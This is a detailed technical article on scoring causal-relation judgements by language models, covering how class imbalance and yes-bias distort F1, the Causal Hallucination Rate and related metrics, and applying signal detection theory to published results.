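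*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports a real example of that 66.7%. The paper tested whether models could tell if particular objects were in an image, and used F1 as its main score. The correct answer was yes for half the questions. In two of the three versions of the test, a model called MultiModal-GPT said yes to every question and scored 66.67%. The paper also reported how often each model said yes, so readers could see how MultiModal-GPT got that score.

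A model that can't tell related pairs from unrelated ones gets its best expected F1 by always saying yes. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this for any prevalence π above zero. If such a model says yes to a random share *q* of the pairs, its expected F1 is 2π*q* / (π + *q*), which rises with *q*. On the EventStoryLine pairs, going from yes half the time to yes every time would raise F1 from about 26% to 30% without any improvement in judgement.

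Maximising F1 also favours saying yes for models that can tell the pairs apart. Lipton and colleagues consider a model that gives accurate probabilities, so that about 30% of the pairs it rates at 30% really are causal. To maximise F1, it should say yes whenever the probability is at least half of the best F1 it can reach. If that best score is 60%, it should say yes to a pair it rates at only 30%. Because F1 can't exceed 100%, the threshold is never above 50%, and it is usually well below.

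When few of the correct answers are yes, a model that always says no has higher accuracy than one that always says yes, but a lower F1. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) has an example of each. It gave 17 models descriptions of which variables are correlated and asked whether a causal claim followed. The claim followed in about 15% of the test questions. GPT-3 Ada never correctly said yes, yet its accuracy of 84.77% was the highest of the 17 models. Its F1 was 0. GPT-3 Curie said yes every time and had an accuracy of 15.23% and an F1 of 26.43%, which matches the formula.

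The paper's main score was F1, on which Curie beat GPT-3.5 (21.69%) and was not far behind GPT-4 (29.08%). Seven models had a higher F1 than Curie, and their precision and recall imply that five of them said yes to roughly 80% or more of the questions. The paper compared the models with random guessing and with always choosing the more common answer. It did not compare them with always saying yes, which scores higher on F1 than either.

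In Gao and colleagues' tests on MAVEN-ERE, text-davinci-002 had an F1 score of 32.4%, while always answering yes would have scored about 29%. GPT-4's F1 dropped from 42.2% on EventStoryLine to 11.5% on Causal-TimeBank. It judged pairs almost equally well on both datasets, so the drop was almost entirely due to how rare causal pairs are in Causal-TimeBank, where always answering yes would score about 8%.

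### What the other summary scores do

Mean class accuracy gives both classes equal weight, however common each one is. By this measure, judges A and B each score 70% on any mix of pairs, and a model that always says yes or always says no scores 50%.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between a model's answers and the correct labels when yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Perfect answers give 1, and answers unrelated to the labels give about 0. In terms of true and false positives and negatives, it is

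MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Cohen's kappa is the model's gain in accuracy over chance, divided by the largest gain possible. The accuracy expected by chance depends on how often the model says yes and how often yes is correct.

The table shows how a constant answer and a change in prevalence affect each score. The last three columns give judge A's score, then judge B's.

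| Score | Always-yes | Always-no | 17.7% causal | 50% causal | 90% causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | π | 1 − π | 63.5% / 76.5% | 70% / 70% | 78% / 62% |
| F1 | 2π / (1 + π) | 0 | 44% / 47% | 73% / 67% | 87% / 74% |
| Mean class accuracy | 50% | 50% | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% |
| MCC | undefined, usually set to 0 | undefined, usually set to 0 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.24 |
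| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.25 / 0.16 |

When a model always gives the same answer, the MCC formula becomes zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman argue for setting the result to 0, because MCC approaches 0 when a very small number replaces the zeros in the confusion matrix. Baygin and colleagues note that scikit-learn, a widely used software library, also returns 0.

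Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 because MCC is high only when a model does well on both classes. In one of their examples, a classifier gets 47 of 50 positive cases right but only 5 of 50 negative ones. Its F1 is 66%, but its MCC is only 0.07. Zhao and Yan report almost the same MCC, 0.075, for Qwen2.5-1.5B before further training, meaning that its answers were barely correlated with the labels.

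MCC and kappa still change with prevalence, so a difference in scores between two datasets may have nothing to do with the model. On both metrics, B scores higher than A on the EventStoryLine pairs, but A scores higher at 90% prevalence. Kappa can be especially hard to interpret. Baygin and colleagues construct two sets of results with the same 85% accuracy, but kappa is 0.70 for one and 0.32 for the other because one class is much more common in the second set.

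Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer mean class accuracy for choosing a language model to grade other models' responses. Suppose one model breaks a rule in 10% of its responses and another in 20%. A grader with judge A's rates would report 44% and 48%, and one with judge B's rates would report 24% and 28%. Both graders multiply the real difference of 10 points by TPR + TNR − 1, here 0.4, and so report a difference of 4 points. This factor rises and falls with mean class accuracy, and it is 0 for a grader that says yes to everything. Such a grader reports 100% whatever the true rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

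Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three graders, where the best grader was the one that was best at ranking models in the right order. Picking the grader with the highest mean class accuracy found the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. This supports using mean class accuracy to choose graders for ranking models, but not necessarily for other purposes.

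Mean class accuracy is easy to confuse with overall accuracy, and Zhao and Yan may have done so. They list GPT-4's mean class accuracy on EventStoryLine as 51.40%, which matches the overall accuracy in Gao and colleagues' results, where the mean of the two class accuracies is 68%. Zhao and Yan's table puts GPT-4 far behind their further-trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 66%, but at 68% GPT-4 would be slightly ahead.

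### What a balanced test leaves out

Researchers can avoid the prevalence problem by testing equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs. Overall accuracy then equals mean class accuracy, and a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

But even on a balanced test, overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a model makes more often. Suppose a test has 1,000 causal and 1,000 non-causal pairs. Judge A misses 200 real relations and asserts 400 false ones, while judge B misses 400 and asserts 200. Each makes 600 errors and scores 70%. Similarly, a model that always says yes, a model that always says no and a coin flip all score about 50%. Reporting accuracy separately for causal and non-causal pairs distinguishes these cases, as does reporting the difference between the two accuracies, called the class gap. The share of yes answers also works on a balanced set, where the correct share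 is 50%. Judge A says yes to 60% of the pairs and judge B to 40%.

Balancing also wastes data. Cutting EventStoryLine to equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs would discard 11,630 labelled non-causal pairs. Averaging the model's accuracy on the two classes estimates its accuracy on a balanced set while using every pair.

Neither method makes results from different datasets fully comparable, because each removes the effect of the class mix only if the pairs within each class are equally difficult across datasets. Baygin and colleagues warn that this is rarely true of real data. For instance, non-causal pairs from different sentences may be easier or harder to reject than pairs from the same sentence.

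### When plain accuracy is the right figure

Unlike the other scores, accuracy has a simple meaning. It estimates the probability that an answer is correct, though only for one dataset's mix of classes, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) observes. If a test has the same prevalence as the material a user will give the model, and a false yes does as much harm as a false no, the most accurate model will do the least harm. Under these conditions, a user working with news like EventStoryLine should prefer judge B to judge A, because B will make about 24 errors per 100 pairs and A about 36.

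Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, formalize this argument but think its conditions seldom hold in practice. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common score at two of them. The condition about prevalence is the easier one to check. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, advises comparing the prevalence in a study with that in the population where the system will be used.

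Treating missed links and false links as equally bad is harder to defend for causal relations. On the EventStoryLine pairs, always answering no makes only about 18 errors per 100, fewer than either judge. If both errors were equally bad, the best of the options considered here would be to leave the causal graph empty. Anyone who finds that absurd must think that missing a real link is worse than adding a false one. Judge B becomes better than always answering no once a missed link is about 1.6 times as bad as a false one, and judge A becomes better than judge B at about 4.7 times.

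That second figure is the ratio of non-causal to causal pairs in the data. It is also the weight that a missed link has in mean class accuracy, which is why the two judges get equal scores. Using mean class accuracy therefore means accepting an assumption about how harmful each kind of error is, and that assumption changes with the dataset. On Zhao and Yan's version of Causal-TimeBank, one missed link would count as much as 25 false ones. A user who has both rates can instead choose the error weights and prevalence that apply and work out which model does less harm.

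## What does the Causal Hallucination Rate measure, and what does it miss?

The Causal Hallucination Rate (CHR) is a model's accuracy on causal pairs minus its accuracy on non-causal pairs. Zhao and Yan introduced it in July 2026, writing that event causality identification had no metric for causal hallucination. In terms of the two rates,

CHR = TPR − TNR.

The Causal Hallucination Rate is another name for the class gap. Zhao and Yan treat any value above zero as causal hallucination and any value below zero as a leaning toward "not causal".

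An almost identical measure had appeared four months earlier, in a paper that Zhao and Yan wrote with two colleagues. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*, defined the Causal Bias Index (CBI) as the absolute value of the same difference:

CBI = |TPR − TNR|.

CBI shows how much a model's accuracy differs between causal and non-causal pairs, but not which accuracy is higher. If judge A accepts 80% of causal pairs and rejects 60% of non-causal ones, and judge B accepts 60% and rejects 80%, both have a CBI of 20. CHR distinguishes them, at +20 for A and −20 for B.

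The word "rate" is misleading because CHR is a difference between two shares and can be anywhere from −100 to 100. A CHR of 6% does not mean that 6% of a model's answers are hallucinations. After Zhao and Yan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, its CHR was 6.26, but it answered yes to 37% of the non-causal pairs.

### A count of yes answers

If every answer is a yes or a no, TNR is 1 − FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate, and

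CHR = TPR + FPR − 1.

The two rates on the right are how often the model says yes to causal pairs and to non-causal pairs. On a test with equal numbers of each, their average is the share of all answers that are yes. CHR is twice that share minus one, or the share of yeses minus the share of noes. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B would say yes to 91.8% of the pairs on such a test and no to 8.2%. The difference, before rounding, is its CHR of 83.5.

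So CHR contains the same information as a count of yes answers on a balanced test. But CHR doesn't require a balanced test, because neither accuracy depends on prevalence.

Whether the yeses go to the right pairs is a separate matter, and mean class accuracy measures that. It equals (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, so it depends on the difference between the two yes rates, while CHR depends on their sum. From the two figures together, a reader can recover both accuracies:

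TPR = mean class accuracy + CHR / 2

TNR = mean class accuracy − CHR / 2

Zhao and Yan report a CHR of 83.54 and a mean class accuracy of 52.97 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding half the CHR (41.77) to the mean shows that the model accepted 94.7% of the causal pairs, and subtracting it shows that the model rejected 11.2% of the non-causal ones. The second figure matches the true negative rate of 11.20% that they report separately.

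### Untuned models and earlier methods

The next table applies this calculation to the models that Zhao and Yan tested on EventStoryLine without fine-tuning, and to three earlier methods. The last two columns are calculated, except for the GPT-4 values, which come from Gao and colleagues. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model or method | CHR | Mean class accuracy | Causal pairs right | Non-causal pairs right |
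|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.43 | 57.36 | 79.1 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4 | 53.30 | 68.05 (printed as 51.40) | 94.7 | 41.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.59 | 58.97 | 89.3 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.27 | 58.76 | 88.9 | 28.6 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 76.43 | 55.58 | 93.8 | 17.4 |
| Llama3.2-1B, step by step | 60.43 | 50.74 | 81.0 | 20.5 |
| Llama3.2-1B, two worked examples | 58.42 | 46.43 | 75.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.54 | 52.97 | 94.7 | 11.2 |
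| Qwen2.5-1.5B, step by step | 69.77 | 51.48 | 86.4 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two worked examples | 69.57 | 55.32 | 90.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with Dr.ECI | 100.00 | 50.00 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with MuTQA | 46.03 | 28.82 | 51.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with MRBalance | 82.45 | 59.10 | 100.3 | 17.9 |

Two rows contain errors. The mean class accuracy printed for GPT-4 is actually its overall accuracy. MRBalance, a method in which several copies of a model debate each question, has a printed CHR of 82.45. Its mean class accuracy therefore can't exceed 58.8, even if it accepts every causal pair, but the printed value is higher, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

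The three earlier methods did badly partly because Zhao and Yan ran them on Qwen2.5-1.5B instead of the larger models their inventors used. Dr.ECI labeled every pair as causal in their test, but it doesn't always do so. *A Survey of Event Causality Identification* lists its recall on the same dataset as 75.4%, which means it missed about a quarter of the causal pairs.

CHR also varies between papers that test the same model. Zhao and Yan's figure for GPT-3.5-turbo is 43, while Gao and colleagues' results give 26. The model accepted about the same share of causal pairs in both tests, 79% and 80%, but rejected 36% of the non-causal pairs in the first and 54% in the second. The two teams worded the question differently and may have used different versions of the model.

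### A better CHR can come with worse answers

MuTQA made Qwen2.5-1.5B less accurate on both causal and non-causal pairs, yet it scored best of the three methods on CHR, lowering it from 84 to 46. The share of non-causal pairs the model rejected fell from 11.2% to 5.8%, and CHR fell only because accuracy on causal pairs dropped much further.

A coin flip would get a better CHR than every model in the table. It would accept half of the causal pairs and reject half of the non-causal ones, which gives a CHR of zero. A model that gets every pair right also scores zero, as does one that gets every pair wrong.

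CHR can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model says yes to 70% of the causal pairs and 30% of the non-causal ones. If it improves to 90% on the causal pairs and stays at 30% on the others, its CHR goes from 0 to 20. By Zhao and Yan's reading, it has started to hallucinate, although it asserts no more false relations than before.

Comparisons between ordinary models have the same problem. GPT-4 and the untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B both accepted 94.7% of the causal pairs, but GPT-4's CHR is 30 points lower because it rejected many more of the non-causal pairs. GPT-4 may lean less toward yes, or it may be better at telling the pairs apart. CHR mixes these two effects, and separating them requires signal detection theory.

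Zhao and Yan report mean class accuracy alongside CHR in their main results, but they report CHR without it in the preliminary experiments they used to choose their training data. Those experiments can't show whether the choices that lowered CHR also made the answers more accurate.

### Answers that are neither yes nor no

A mean class accuracy of 28.82% is strange because guessing would give about 50%. If MuTQA's answers were all a clear yes or no, the model said yes to 52% of the causal pairs and 94% of the non-causal ones. Reversing those answers would raise its mean class accuracy to 71%, which is higher than GPT-4's.

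More likely, many responses contained no usable answer and counted as wrong. Suppose 42% of the responses for each kind of pair were unusable, and the model said yes to 90% of the rest, whether or not the pair was causal. It would then get 52% of the causal pairs and 6% of the non-causal pairs right, which are MuTQA's figures. Among the pairs it answered, the gap between the two accuracies would be 80 points, about the same as without MuTQA. The apparent improvement could therefore come entirely from failures to answer. Zhao and Yan don't explain how they scored such responses, so this remains a guess.

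Unclear answers can reverse the sign of CHR, depending on which formula is used. A model might say yes to 60% of the causal pairs and no to the other 40%. For non-causal pairs, it might say yes to 20%, no to 40%, and reply that the text doesn't settle the matter for the remaining 40%. If those unclear replies count as wrong, its accuracies are 60% and 40%, and its CHR is +20. But on a balanced test it says yes only 40% of the time, and the formula based on yes rates gives −20. The two formulas differ by exactly the share of non-causal pairs without a clear answer.

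Zhao, Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B often wrote that "the contextual information is limited and requires further confirmation" and then answered "non-causal". A scoring program that extracts the final answer would record a no, while one that rejects any hedged reply would record nothing. Switching from one program to the other would change the model's CHR even though its behaviour had stayed the same.

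### Are non-causal pairs simply harder?

CHR compares accuracy on two different sets of questions. If the non-causal pairs are harder, a model with no preference for yes will still do worse on them. They are plausibly harder in news stories, where events with no causal link are often still closely related, while some causal pairs come with a word such as "because".

The gap between accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs depends on the dataset. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo was 57 points more accurate on causal pairs than on non-causal ones in MAVEN-ERE, but only 9 points more accurate in e-CARE, where text-davinci-002's gap reversed.

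Zhao, Li and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. They grouped event pairs from EventStoryLine by document length, with 800 pairs in each group, half of them causal. They also matched the groups for the number of events per document and the distance between the paired events. The table shows the class gap in each group, with two kinds of average. The signed averages are calculated from their figures.

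| Model | Under 300 words | 300–600 words | 600–1,000 words | Average ignoring signs | Average with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +4.2 | +20.3 | +46.8 | 23.8 | +23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, step by step | −46.5 | −31.7 | +5.7 | 28.0 | −24.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −41.5 | −5.7 | +8.7 | 18.6 | −12.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −8.0 | +8.0 | +29.3 | 15.1 | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −26.5 | +13.5 | +20.0 | 20.0 | +2.3 |
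| Qwen2.5-14B | −49.3 | −23.2 | −12.3 | 28.3 | −28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | +35.6 | +41.8 | +44.7 | 40.7 | +40.7 |

Every model in the table moves toward yes as the documents get longer. When the researchers instead grouped pairs by the number of events in the document, all of these models moved toward no between the group with the fewest events and the group with the most. Since the models share these shifts, the shifts must depend partly on the texts. Non-causal pairs may be harder to reject in long documents, or long documents may make models readier to say yes. The class gap would look the same in either case.

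Harder pairs can't explain the differences within a column, though. On the same short documents, Qwen2.5-14B did better on non-causal pairs and its retrained version did better on causal ones. If the non-causal pairs were harder, both models should have done worse on them. CHR is therefore more trustworthy for comparing models on the same pairs than for measuring one model alone.

Difficulty also affects CHR less when a model says yes to nearly everything. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a CHR between 83 and 85 on EventStoryLine, Causal-TimeBank and MAVEN-ERE, although the three datasets differ greatly in what they count as a cause. However, its CHR fell to 55 on EventStoryLine pairs from different sentences. Llama3.2-1B's CHR rose from 76 to 94 on those pairs, so the pairs alone can't explain the change.

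### Causes that nobody marked

A non-causal label often means only that no annotator marked a link, so a model that correctly answers yes can be counted as hallucinating. *EventFull* (Eirew, Nachshoni and colleagues, 2024) explains that checking every pair of events is usually impractical because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of events. It also reports that EventStoryLine's annotators considered only pairs within two consecutive sentences, and that other researchers have criticised MAVEN-ERE's annotation as incomplete.

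Caselli and Inel (2018), in *Crowdsourcing StoryLines*, compared the expert labels in EventStoryLine with the judgements of a crowd. They used 1,204 sentences containing 7,778 pairs of events, and the experts had marked 1,540 of those pairs as linked. Fifteen paid workers read each sentence and ticked every statement they thought valid, such as "bombs causes war". The workers had no guidelines or examples. Caselli and Inel gave more weight to workers who usually agreed with the others.

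At a threshold of roughly half the workers, the crowd linked 1,420 pairs that the experts had not. Caselli and Inel inspected a fifth of these pairs and judged 49.65% of those inspected valid. At a stricter threshold of 0.7, the crowd linked only 342 extra pairs, but 63% of those inspected were valid. Some of the crowd's other links were plainly wrong. For example, in a report on an earthquake that killed at least five people, workers linked the deaths to the earthquake that caused the 2004 tsunami.

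If half of the 1,420 extra pairs are real, the experts missed about 700 links, or 11% of the pairs they left unmarked. The true figure could be higher, because the crowd will have missed some links too. It could also be lower by a stricter standard, because Caselli and Inel counted almost any explanatory connection, though EventStoryLine's own definition is also fairly loose.

An error of this size matters most for good models. A perfect judge would say yes to the 11% of "non-causal" pairs that are really causal, and so would get a CHR of 11. If GPT-4 accepts these mislabeled pairs as often as it accepts those marked causal, correcting the labels would lower its false positive rate from 58.6% to about 54% and its CHR from 53 to about 49. Qwen2.5-1.5B's CHR would drop by less than one point. For GPT-4's CHR to fall to zero, about 60% of the "non-causal" pairs would have to be really causal,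 far more than the audit suggests.

Missing labels therefore don't explain the large gaps in EventStoryLine well, but they are a reason to distrust differences of a few points between models whose CHR is already low. They may affect Causal-TimeBank more, because its annotators deliberately left out causes that a reader has to infer, but Caselli and Inel's check doesn't cover that dataset.

Some pairs are also labeled causal when they are not. EventStoryLine extends its hand-marked causal links to other mentions of the same events, and *Identifying while Learning for Document Event Causality Identification* reports that this produced some "causal" pairs whose two words refer to the same event. Removing these pairs and correcting six documents with circular causal links cut the number of links from 5,625 to 5,478. Only 19 of the 147 removed links were within a sentence.

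For MAVEN-ERE, Wang and colleagues told annotators that they could skip a link from A to C if they had already linked A to B and B to C, and a program added the skipped links. *A Survey of Event Causality Identification* warns that these automatic links are not always appropriate. A model that rightly rejects such a link loses accuracy on causal pairs, which lowers its CHR and can make it look less prone to hallucination than it is.

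Some pairs have no clear right answer. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (2026), a shared test on finding the direct causes of real events, had three annotators grade each candidate as having no causal relation, a moderate one or a strong one, because real causal relations are often not fully determinate. A yes-or-no dataset has to label the moderate cases as either causal or non-causal. Labeling them non-causal raises the CHR of a model that accepts them, and labeling them causal lowers the CHR of a model that rejects them.

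Eirew and colleagues built an annotation tool that makes sure someone classifies every pair of events. It saves work by showing annotators only earlier events as possible causes. In a pilot, three non-experts classified all 816 pairs among 102 events in six news documents. Their average agreement on causes was 0.78, measured by kappa. In a dataset made this way, a non-causal label would at least mean that someone had considered a causal link and rejected it.

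### Averaging gaps

The average Causal Bias Index also doesn't show whether a model leans toward yes or no. Zhao, Li and colleagues mark the direction of each gap in their tables with a plus or minus sign, but they ignore the signs when they average. In the table above, GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5-7B have similar averages, 18.6 and 20.0. GPT-4.1-nano leaned strongly toward no on short documents and only slightly either way on longer ones, while Qwen2.5-7B leaned toward no on short documents and toward yes on longer ones.

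Averaging the signed gaps can also mislead. Qwen2.5-7B's signed average is only +2.3, which makes it look almost neutral, although its gap was at least 13 points in either direction in every group. Because the groups are equally large, its CHR on all the pairs together would also be +2.3. A CHR near zero on a large test can therefore hide opposite leanings on different kinds of text, which the unsigned average is better at revealing.

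But unsigned gaps never cancel out, so chance alone produces a positive average. In another part of the study, where each group contains only 240 pairs, a model that is right 70% of the time on both kinds of pair would still have an average CBI of about 5 from random variation. Dividing the same data into smaller groups would raise the figure further.

### The false positive rate as a rival

The false positive rate is a more direct measure than CHR of how often a model asserts relations that aren't there, which is what CHR's name suggests. It doesn't depend on how many real causes the model finds, and unclear answers don't count as yes.

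*Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also treats causal hallucinations as false positives, but measures success by precision, recall and F1. Its method, MEFA, prompts a model with six smaller questions about each pair of events, such as which came first and whether the second could have happened without the first, and combines the answers into a score. On Causal-TimeBank, Qwen2.5-32B reached 23.4% precision and 89.5% recall with MEFA, up from 12.3% and 71.0% with a simple prompt that asked about each pair in both orders.

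About 4% of the pairs in that dataset are causal, which implies that the false positive rate fell from roughly 22% to 13% while CHR rose from about −7 to +2. These figures are estimates because Zeng and colleagues averaged their scores over five random samples. By Zhao and Yan's definition, the model went from leaning slightly toward answering "no" to slight causal hallucination, even though it asserted fewer false causal relations and found more of the real ones.

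The false positive rate can't distinguish a model that always says no from one that is always right, since both score 0%. A high rate also doesn't prove a leaning toward yes, since a coin flip scores 50%. CHR handles both cases better, giving −100 to the model that always says no and zero to the coin flip. Missing labels and hard non-causal pairs distort the false positive rate as much as they distort CHR, because the false positive rate depends entirely on non-causal pairs.

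Paired with the true positive rate, the false positive rate gives the same information as CHR and mean class accuracy if every answer is a clear yes or no, and readers don't have to do any algebra. Zhao and Yan report the false positive rate only for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it fell from 88.80% to 37.13% after fine-tuning.

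## How can a leaning toward yes be separated from poor judgement?

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separately estimates how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart and how readily it says yes. It needs only the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so a reader can apply it to published results without rerunning the model.

The problem is older than language models. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that the disagreement seemed mysterious until researchers found that it came partly from different response biases. Some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image positive.

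### Evidence and a threshold

The theory assumes that every case gives the judge some amount of evidence on a single scale. For two events in a text, this would be how causal the pair looks. Causal pairs look more causal on average, but some non-causal pairs look more causal than some causal ones. The judge sets a threshold and says yes to every pair above it.

The amounts of evidence form two overlapping distributions, one for non-causal pairs and one for causal pairs. The simplest version of the theory assumes both are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the discrimination, d′. Lowering the threshold produces more right yeses and more wrong ones. To get more right ones and fewer wrong ones, the judge needs distributions that overlap less.

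In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, the two distributions peak at 0 and 2, and the threshold is at 0.5. The true positive rate is the share of the upper distribution above the threshold, about 93%, and the false positive rate is the share of the lower distribution above it, about 31%.

Real results require the reverse calculation, from the rates to the distributions. It uses the inverse normal function, z, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Let H be the true positive rate, F the false positive rate and t the threshold, with the non-causal peak at 0. A share F of the non-causal pairs lies above the threshold, so t = −z(F). A share H of the causal pairs lies above it, and their peak is at d′, so t = d′ − z(H). Setting the two equal gives

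d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Halfway between the peaks, at d′/2, a judge favours neither answer. The criterion, c, is the distance from that neutral point to the threshold, t − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A negative c means the judge leans toward yes, and a positive c means it leans toward no. In the worked example, c is −0.5. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell the two kinds apart. A model that says yes to a random 90% of pairs has a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.28.

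Judge A, who accepts 80% of causal pairs and 40% of non-causal ones, has a d′ of 1.10 and a c of −0.29. Judge B, who accepts 60% and 20%, has the same d′ but a c of +0.29, so B tells the two kinds of pair apart equally well but leans toward no, whereas A leans toward yes.

Mean class accuracy is also the same for A and B, but only because their thresholds are equally far from the neutral point. A judge with a d′ of 1.40 has a mean class accuracy of 76% with a neutral threshold and 68% with a c of −0.92. A leaning in either direction therefore lowers mean class accuracy, even though prevalence does not affect it.

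### GPT-4 and an older model

The table applies the formulas to Gao and colleagues' EventStoryLine results and to Zhao and Yan's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B before fine-tuning. Rates and accuracies are percentages.

| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate | Mean class accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 0.67 | −0.51 |
| text-davinci-003 | 74.4 | 32.3 | 71.1 | 1.12 | −0.10 |
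| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.2 | 45.6 | 67.3 | 0.96 | −0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 94.7 | 58.6 | 68.1 | 1.40 | −0.92 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 59.5 | 16.4 | 71.6 | 1.22 | +0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94.7 | 88.8 | 53.0 | 0.40 | −1.42 |

GPT-4 has higher estimated discrimination than text-davinci-003, but scores lower on both overall accuracy and mean class accuracy because of its threshold. With a neutral threshold, GPT-4 would get about 76% of each kind of pair right and text-davinci-003 about 71%.

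The 0.28 difference in d′ between the two models is inconclusive, because GPT-4's sample held only about 190 causal pairs and it missed about ten of them. Its d′ would be about 1.2 if it had missed 15 and about 1.7 if it had missed five. By the usual approximation, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.32. GPT-4 also has the higher d′ on MAVEN-ERE (1.02 to 0.77) and Causal-TimeBank (1.67 to 0.95), though the Causal-TimeBank result probably depends on a single missed pair.

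By these estimates, GPT-4 had a lower CHR than Qwen2.5-1.5B because it leaned less toward yes and judged better, and the two models differed more in judgement than in leaning.

On the yes-or-no version of COPA, the four OpenAI models differ almost entirely in their threshold for saying yes. Their d′ stays between 1.57 and 1.78, while c falls from +0.65 for text-davinci-002 through +0.04 and −0.98 to −1.16 for GPT-4. The newer models were no worse at telling a real cause from a false one, but they needed much less evidence to say yes.

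A leaning is not always a mistake. If non-causal pairs are more common, a judge who wants the highest overall accuracy should demand more evidence before saying yes. The best threshold lies where a pair is equally likely to be causal or not, and with equally wide distributions this means

c = ln[(1 − π) / π] / d′,

where π is the prevalence and ln the natural logarithm. For GPT-4's discrimination and the mix of pairs in its sample, the best c is about +1.05. With that threshold it would reach about 85% overall accuracy instead of 51%, though always answering no would already give 81%. So GPT-4 leaned strongly in the direction opposite to the one that the data reward.

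### Tracing the whole curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The curve is a straight diagonal if a model can't tell causal pairs from non-causal ones, and it bends further toward the top left corner the better the model can. A model at that corner would accept every causal pair and no others. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen causal pair carries more evidence of causation than a randomly chosen non-causal one, so it is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect judgement. If the evidence for each kind of pair is normally distributed with equal spread, the area can be calculated from d′. On EventStoryLine, this gives 84% for GPT-4 and 78% for text-davinci-003.

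Testing a model once with yes-or-no questions gives only one point on its curve. Curves of many different shapes pass through any point, and the formula for d′ assumes one of them. Stanislaw and Todorov stress that a yes-or-no test cannot check the assumption of equal widths. To check it, the judge has to give ratings, such as "certainly", "probably" and "probably not", because each boundary between two ratings acts as a separate threshold. Researchers can also use the probability that a language model assigns to each answer.

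Gao and colleagues collected neither, but they tested text-davinci-003 on EventStoryLine without worked examples and with nine sets of them. Seven of the ten resulting points appear below.

| Worked examples in the prompt | True positive rate | False positive rate | Mean class accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 32.3 | 71.1 | 1.12 | −0.10 |
| 1 causal, 2 non-causal | 92.4 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 1.06 | −0.90 |
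| 2 causal, 4 non-causal | 98.4 | 81.8 | 58.3 | 1.24 | −1.53 |
| 4 causal, 2 non-causal | 92.8 | 61.8 | 65.5 | 1.16 | −0.88 |
| 4 causal, 48 non-causal | 71.7 | 23.0 | 74.4 | 1.31 | +0.08 |
| 40 causal, 20 non-causal | 86.1 | 40.9 | 72.6 | 1.31 | −0.43 |
| 4 most similar to the question | 95.6 | 72.0 | 61.8 | 1.12 | −1.14 |

Across all ten settings, d′ stays between 1.05 and 1.31 while c ranges from +0.08 to −1.53, so the examples mostly moved the threshold. With two causal and four non-causal examples, mean class accuracy fell by 13 points, but the model's judgement did not get worse, since d′ was slightly higher than without examples. GPT-3.5-turbo shows the same pattern. Text-davinci-002, the weakest of the three, did gain some discrimination, with d′ rising from 0.67 to between 0.83 and 0.91.

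These points also give a rough check on whether the two distributions are equally wide. If both are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope is the width of the non-causal distribution divided by that of the causal one. The ten points lie close to a line with a slope of about 0.94, and a slope of 1 is well within the margin of error, so equal widths are a reasonable assumption for this model and dataset. The check is imperfect because each set of examples may have changed how the model weighed the evidence as well as its threshold.

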